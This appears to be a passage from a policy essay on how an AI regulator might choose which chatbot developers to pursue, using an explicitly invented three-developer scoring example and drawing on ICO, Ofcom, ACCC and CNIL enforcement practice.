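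The ICO used to be blunter about making an example of an organisation. According to *ICO adopts enforcement action plan* (2013), one reason to act was that a case was "necessary to set an example", for instance because the organisation was typical of its sector. Under its 2018 policy, the ICO still considers whether an organisation is representative, but its stated aim is to stop similar problems elsewhere in the sector.

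The ACCC gives extra consideration to cases within its annual priorities, but the factors in these lists are all unweighted. Ofcom considers its factors "in the round", so it could justify pursuing a large company because of the harm, a defiant one because of its record, or a small one because the case would take few resources. That flexibility is useful to Ofcom, but it makes the list a weak defence against the charge that officials chose a company first and found reasons afterwards.

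### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers sell chatbots that make illegal images. The regulator wants to know which case would do the most good for each month of an investigator's time. It could score each case as

value per staff-month = chance the case holds × (harm stopped at the firm + harm stopped at others) ÷ staff-months

One unit of harm might be a thousand illegal images a month. With invented figures, the scores are:

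| Developer | Chance the case holds | Harm stopped at the firm | Harm stopped at others | Staff-months | Value per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large and cooperative | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 1.75 |
| B, mid-sized and defiant | 0.7 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 2.57 |
| C, small and defiant | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2.16 |

The case against B has a 70 per cent chance of stopping 110 units of harm, an expected reduction of 77 units, or 2.57 for each of the 30 staff-months it would take. A has the best lawyers, so the case against it would be slow and uncertain. The case against B would have the largest effect on other developers, because more of them resemble B than A and hardly anyone would hear about a case against C.

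B ranks first, followed by C and then A. A regulator that looked only at harm would rank them A, B, C. If it counted everything except the effect on other developers, C would come first with 1.80, followed by B with 1.40 and A with 1.25.

B's first place therefore depends on the effect on others, the hardest number in the table to estimate. The studies of paper mills and workplaces suggest that such effects can be large, but a regulator can't use them to decide whether to enter 50 or 20. B stays ahead of C as long as the case against it would stop at least 33 units of harm elsewhere. B would also lose its lead if the regulator's chance of losing in court were slightly over 40 per cent instead of 30, or if the case took 36 staff-months instead of 30. A regulator should work out these thresholds before it relies on the ranking, so that it knows which estimates are worth checking.

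The choice also depends on the budget. A regulator with 40 staff-months can pursue either A, which should stop 70 units of harm, or both B and C, which takes 35 staff-months and should stop 87.8. Without the effect on other developers, the two plans would be almost equal, at 50 and 51 units. A regulator with 20 staff-months could finish only the case against C, whatever the scores.

### What the formula leaves out

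The score has no separate term for past conduct, which Ofcom and the ICO both consider, but past conduct should still affect the estimates. The score counts only harm that would continue without a case, and a cooperative developer may fix its product after a letter. If a letter would persuade A to get rid of half its illegal images, a case would stop only the other 50 units, and A's score would fall from 1.75 to about 1.13. The regulator should therefore send the letter before it calculates the scores.

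#### Users who move to a rival

The formula also leaves out harm that moves from one developer to another. If B blocks illegal images, some of its users may make the same images with a chatbot from a rival that the regulator has not acted against.

This could affect the three developers very differently. Most people use A for other things, and might not switch because one feature has gone. B is known for its lax filters, and people use C for little else. Suppose that none of A's illegal images would reappear elsewhere, but two thirds of B's and all of C's would:

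| Developer | Harm stopped at the firm | Harm that reappears at rivals | New value per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1.75 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 1.63 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.36 |

The order is now A, B, C, the same as when ranking by harm alone. The best use of 40 staff-months also changes, because A's case still stops 70 units and the other two together stop only about 51.

A regulator could estimate the real shares by watching what happens when one developer restricts a feature. For example, comparing visits to "nudify" sites before and after X limited Grok's public image-making in January 2026 would have given a rough idea of how many users moved. The comparison would have been imperfect because some people may have learned about such sites from the press coverage.

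If the regulator gives B's rivals a deadline when it opens the first case, users who leave B may find that other chatbots refuse them too. The regulator should therefore assume less displacement the more it expects the case to affect other developers.

#### Rare disasters

Suppose A's model could also help someone cause a disaster with 200,000 units of harm, and a successful case would remove that danger. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the case prevents another 200 units of expected harm and A's score rises to 4.25, far ahead of B. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, A scores 2.00 and stays last. A overtakes B at a chance of about 1 in 3,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

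In such a case the ranking depends on a guess, so a separate rule is probably better. The regulator could decide in advance that a credible risk of mass casualties takes priority over any score. It should also start with an interim order if it has that power, since a slow case with an even chance of failure is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

#### Settling the law

A win can reduce the staff time needed for later cases. Suppose C admits the facts and disputes only whether the law covers its product, so that its case would settle the question for everyone. A staff-month is worth 2.57 units when used on B, so if C's case saved even one staff-month later, C's score would rise to 2.62 and C would come first.

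The saving could be much greater if several developers rely on the same argument. This is a good reason to pursue a small company under a new AI law, where most provisions are untested. But if the regulator lost, every developer could cite the ruling, so the case against C needs to be as strong as it looks.

### Safeguards for the choice

#### Criteria published beforehand

Ofcom's guidance took effect in December 2024, about 13 months before Ofcom opened its case against X, so it can't have written the criteria to fit that case. Ofcom also commits to explaining why if it departs from them.

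An AI regulator could go further by publishing how much each factor counts, or at least which one prevails when they conflict. If it said that harm comes before a company's record, it would have more difficulty pursuing C because of an insult and then justifying it by citing C's unanswered letters.

Published criteria also help outsiders to check a regulator's decisions and hold it to account, though this can embarrass the regulator. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argues in *PR and penalties* that the ICO's published factors have drawn attention to how inconsistently it treats comparable data breaches. Organisations had reported more than 4,500 ransomware incidents to the ICO since 2019, and only a handful had led to a fine.

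#### Written reasons

The regulator should write a short note before it contacts the company, recording the scores, the runner-up, the reasons for not choosing the runner-up, and who made the decision. The note's date matters as much as its content. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic came after the announcement, and that timing counted against the government in the California case.

A note also helps in an ordinary challenge. The campaign group Open Rights Group recalls in *ORG response to ICO enforcement procedural guidance* (2026) that a court in *Delo* accepted the ICO's discretion because the ICO had reached a "rational decision". A regulator can show that its decision was rational more easily with a document from the time than with a witness's memory.

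The regulator should not publish the whole note at once. If A learned that the regulator gave itself only an even chance of winning, it would have good reason to fight. Ofcom normally tells a company why it is taking no action, but publishes its reasons only in unusual cases, such as when the press is already speculating. That protects companies that may have done nothing wrong, but it also means that a company facing a case usually cannot find out why its rival is not. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria and the ranking when the case opens, without naming the other developers, and the rest of the note when the case ends.

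The CNIL also bars its staff from inspecting an organisation in which they have had a job or another interest during the previous three years. An AI regulator may need a similar rule for choosing targets, because some of the people best able to examine a model will have worked for one of the developers or for a competitor. The rule would not stop the head of the agency from choosing a target for political reasons, but the written note might.

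#### A draw between near-equals

The scores for B and C are close, given how rough the estimates are. The regulator could decide in advance to hold a draw among all developers within 20 per cent of the highest score. B has the highest score and C's is 16 per cent lower, so both would enter the draw. A would not, because its score is 32 per cent below B's.

An outside witness should watch the draw. B could still dispute the estimates that put it in the draw, but it could hardly claim that officials preferred C. The draw would also have very little downside in this example, because the regulator has time for both cases and chance decides only which comes first. Drawing from all three would be a mistake, because one time in three it would select A, whose case uses up the whole budget and is expected to stop about 18 fewer units of harm than the other two cases together.

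#### A date for the second case

When the regulator opens the first case, it could announce the date on which it will open a second, against whichever developer scores highest on that date. A and C would have a reason to improve before then, and B could not say that the regulator had let everyone else off.

The regulator has to keep the promise. The cases against B and C together leave five of the 40 staff-months unused, so B's case can overrun by five staff-months before the regulator has to postpone C's. If the regulator expects a longer overrun, it should announce a later date, because missing an announced date would suggest to the other developers that B's lawyers had won them more time.

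### Do published criteria help firms avoid attention?

A company that knows how a regulator chooses can try to look like a low priority for enforcement. Open Rights Group made a similar complaint in *ORG response to the ICO Regulatory Action Policy consultation*, warning that the ICO's approach could be "gamed by bad-faith actors". This might also happen at other agencies. The ACCC announces that it is unlikely to pursue isolated events, and a company outside the CNIL's yearly themes might decide it can safely put off fixing its security.

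Whether this is a problem depends on what the company does to avoid attention. If B learns that harm counts most and halves its illegal images, the regulator gets what it wanted without bringing a case. But B could also refuse to hand over documents and appeal against every request. If this doubled the case from 30 staff-months to 60, B's score would fall to 1.28, moving it from first place to last even if it removed no images.

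The regulator should therefore publish the factors a company can improve only by behaving better, such as harm and its record of ignoring warnings. It can admit that cost and the chance of success also count, but keep its estimates of them private. Its cost estimate should exclude any extra work a company causes by obstructing the investigation, so that B gains nothing in the ranking from being difficult.

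Keeping capacity for cases outside the published priorities deals with much of the remaining problem. The CNIL's four themes accounted for only about 30 per cent of its checks in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), and DPO Consulting's *CNIL 2026 Priorities* (2026) puts the usual share at around 20 per cent. Most other checks follow complaints, reports and news, so a company outside the themes can still be checked. The ACCC also keeps some capacity for cases outside its priorities.

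Victor Nicolle, who runs the CNIL's inspections and sanctions, offered some support for publicity in the annual report, saying that communicating about the regulator's enforcement and inspection policy produces real results. He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures for the effect of publicity. His most striking figure, about 90 per cent compliance, is for websites that had been formally ordered to fix their secure connections.

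Secrecy would not prevent gaming either. A large developer can hire former officials and study past cases to get a good idea of what the regulator looks for, while a small one has to guess. Even Open Rights Group welcomed the ICO's decision to spell out the aggravating factors that would guide its enforcement.
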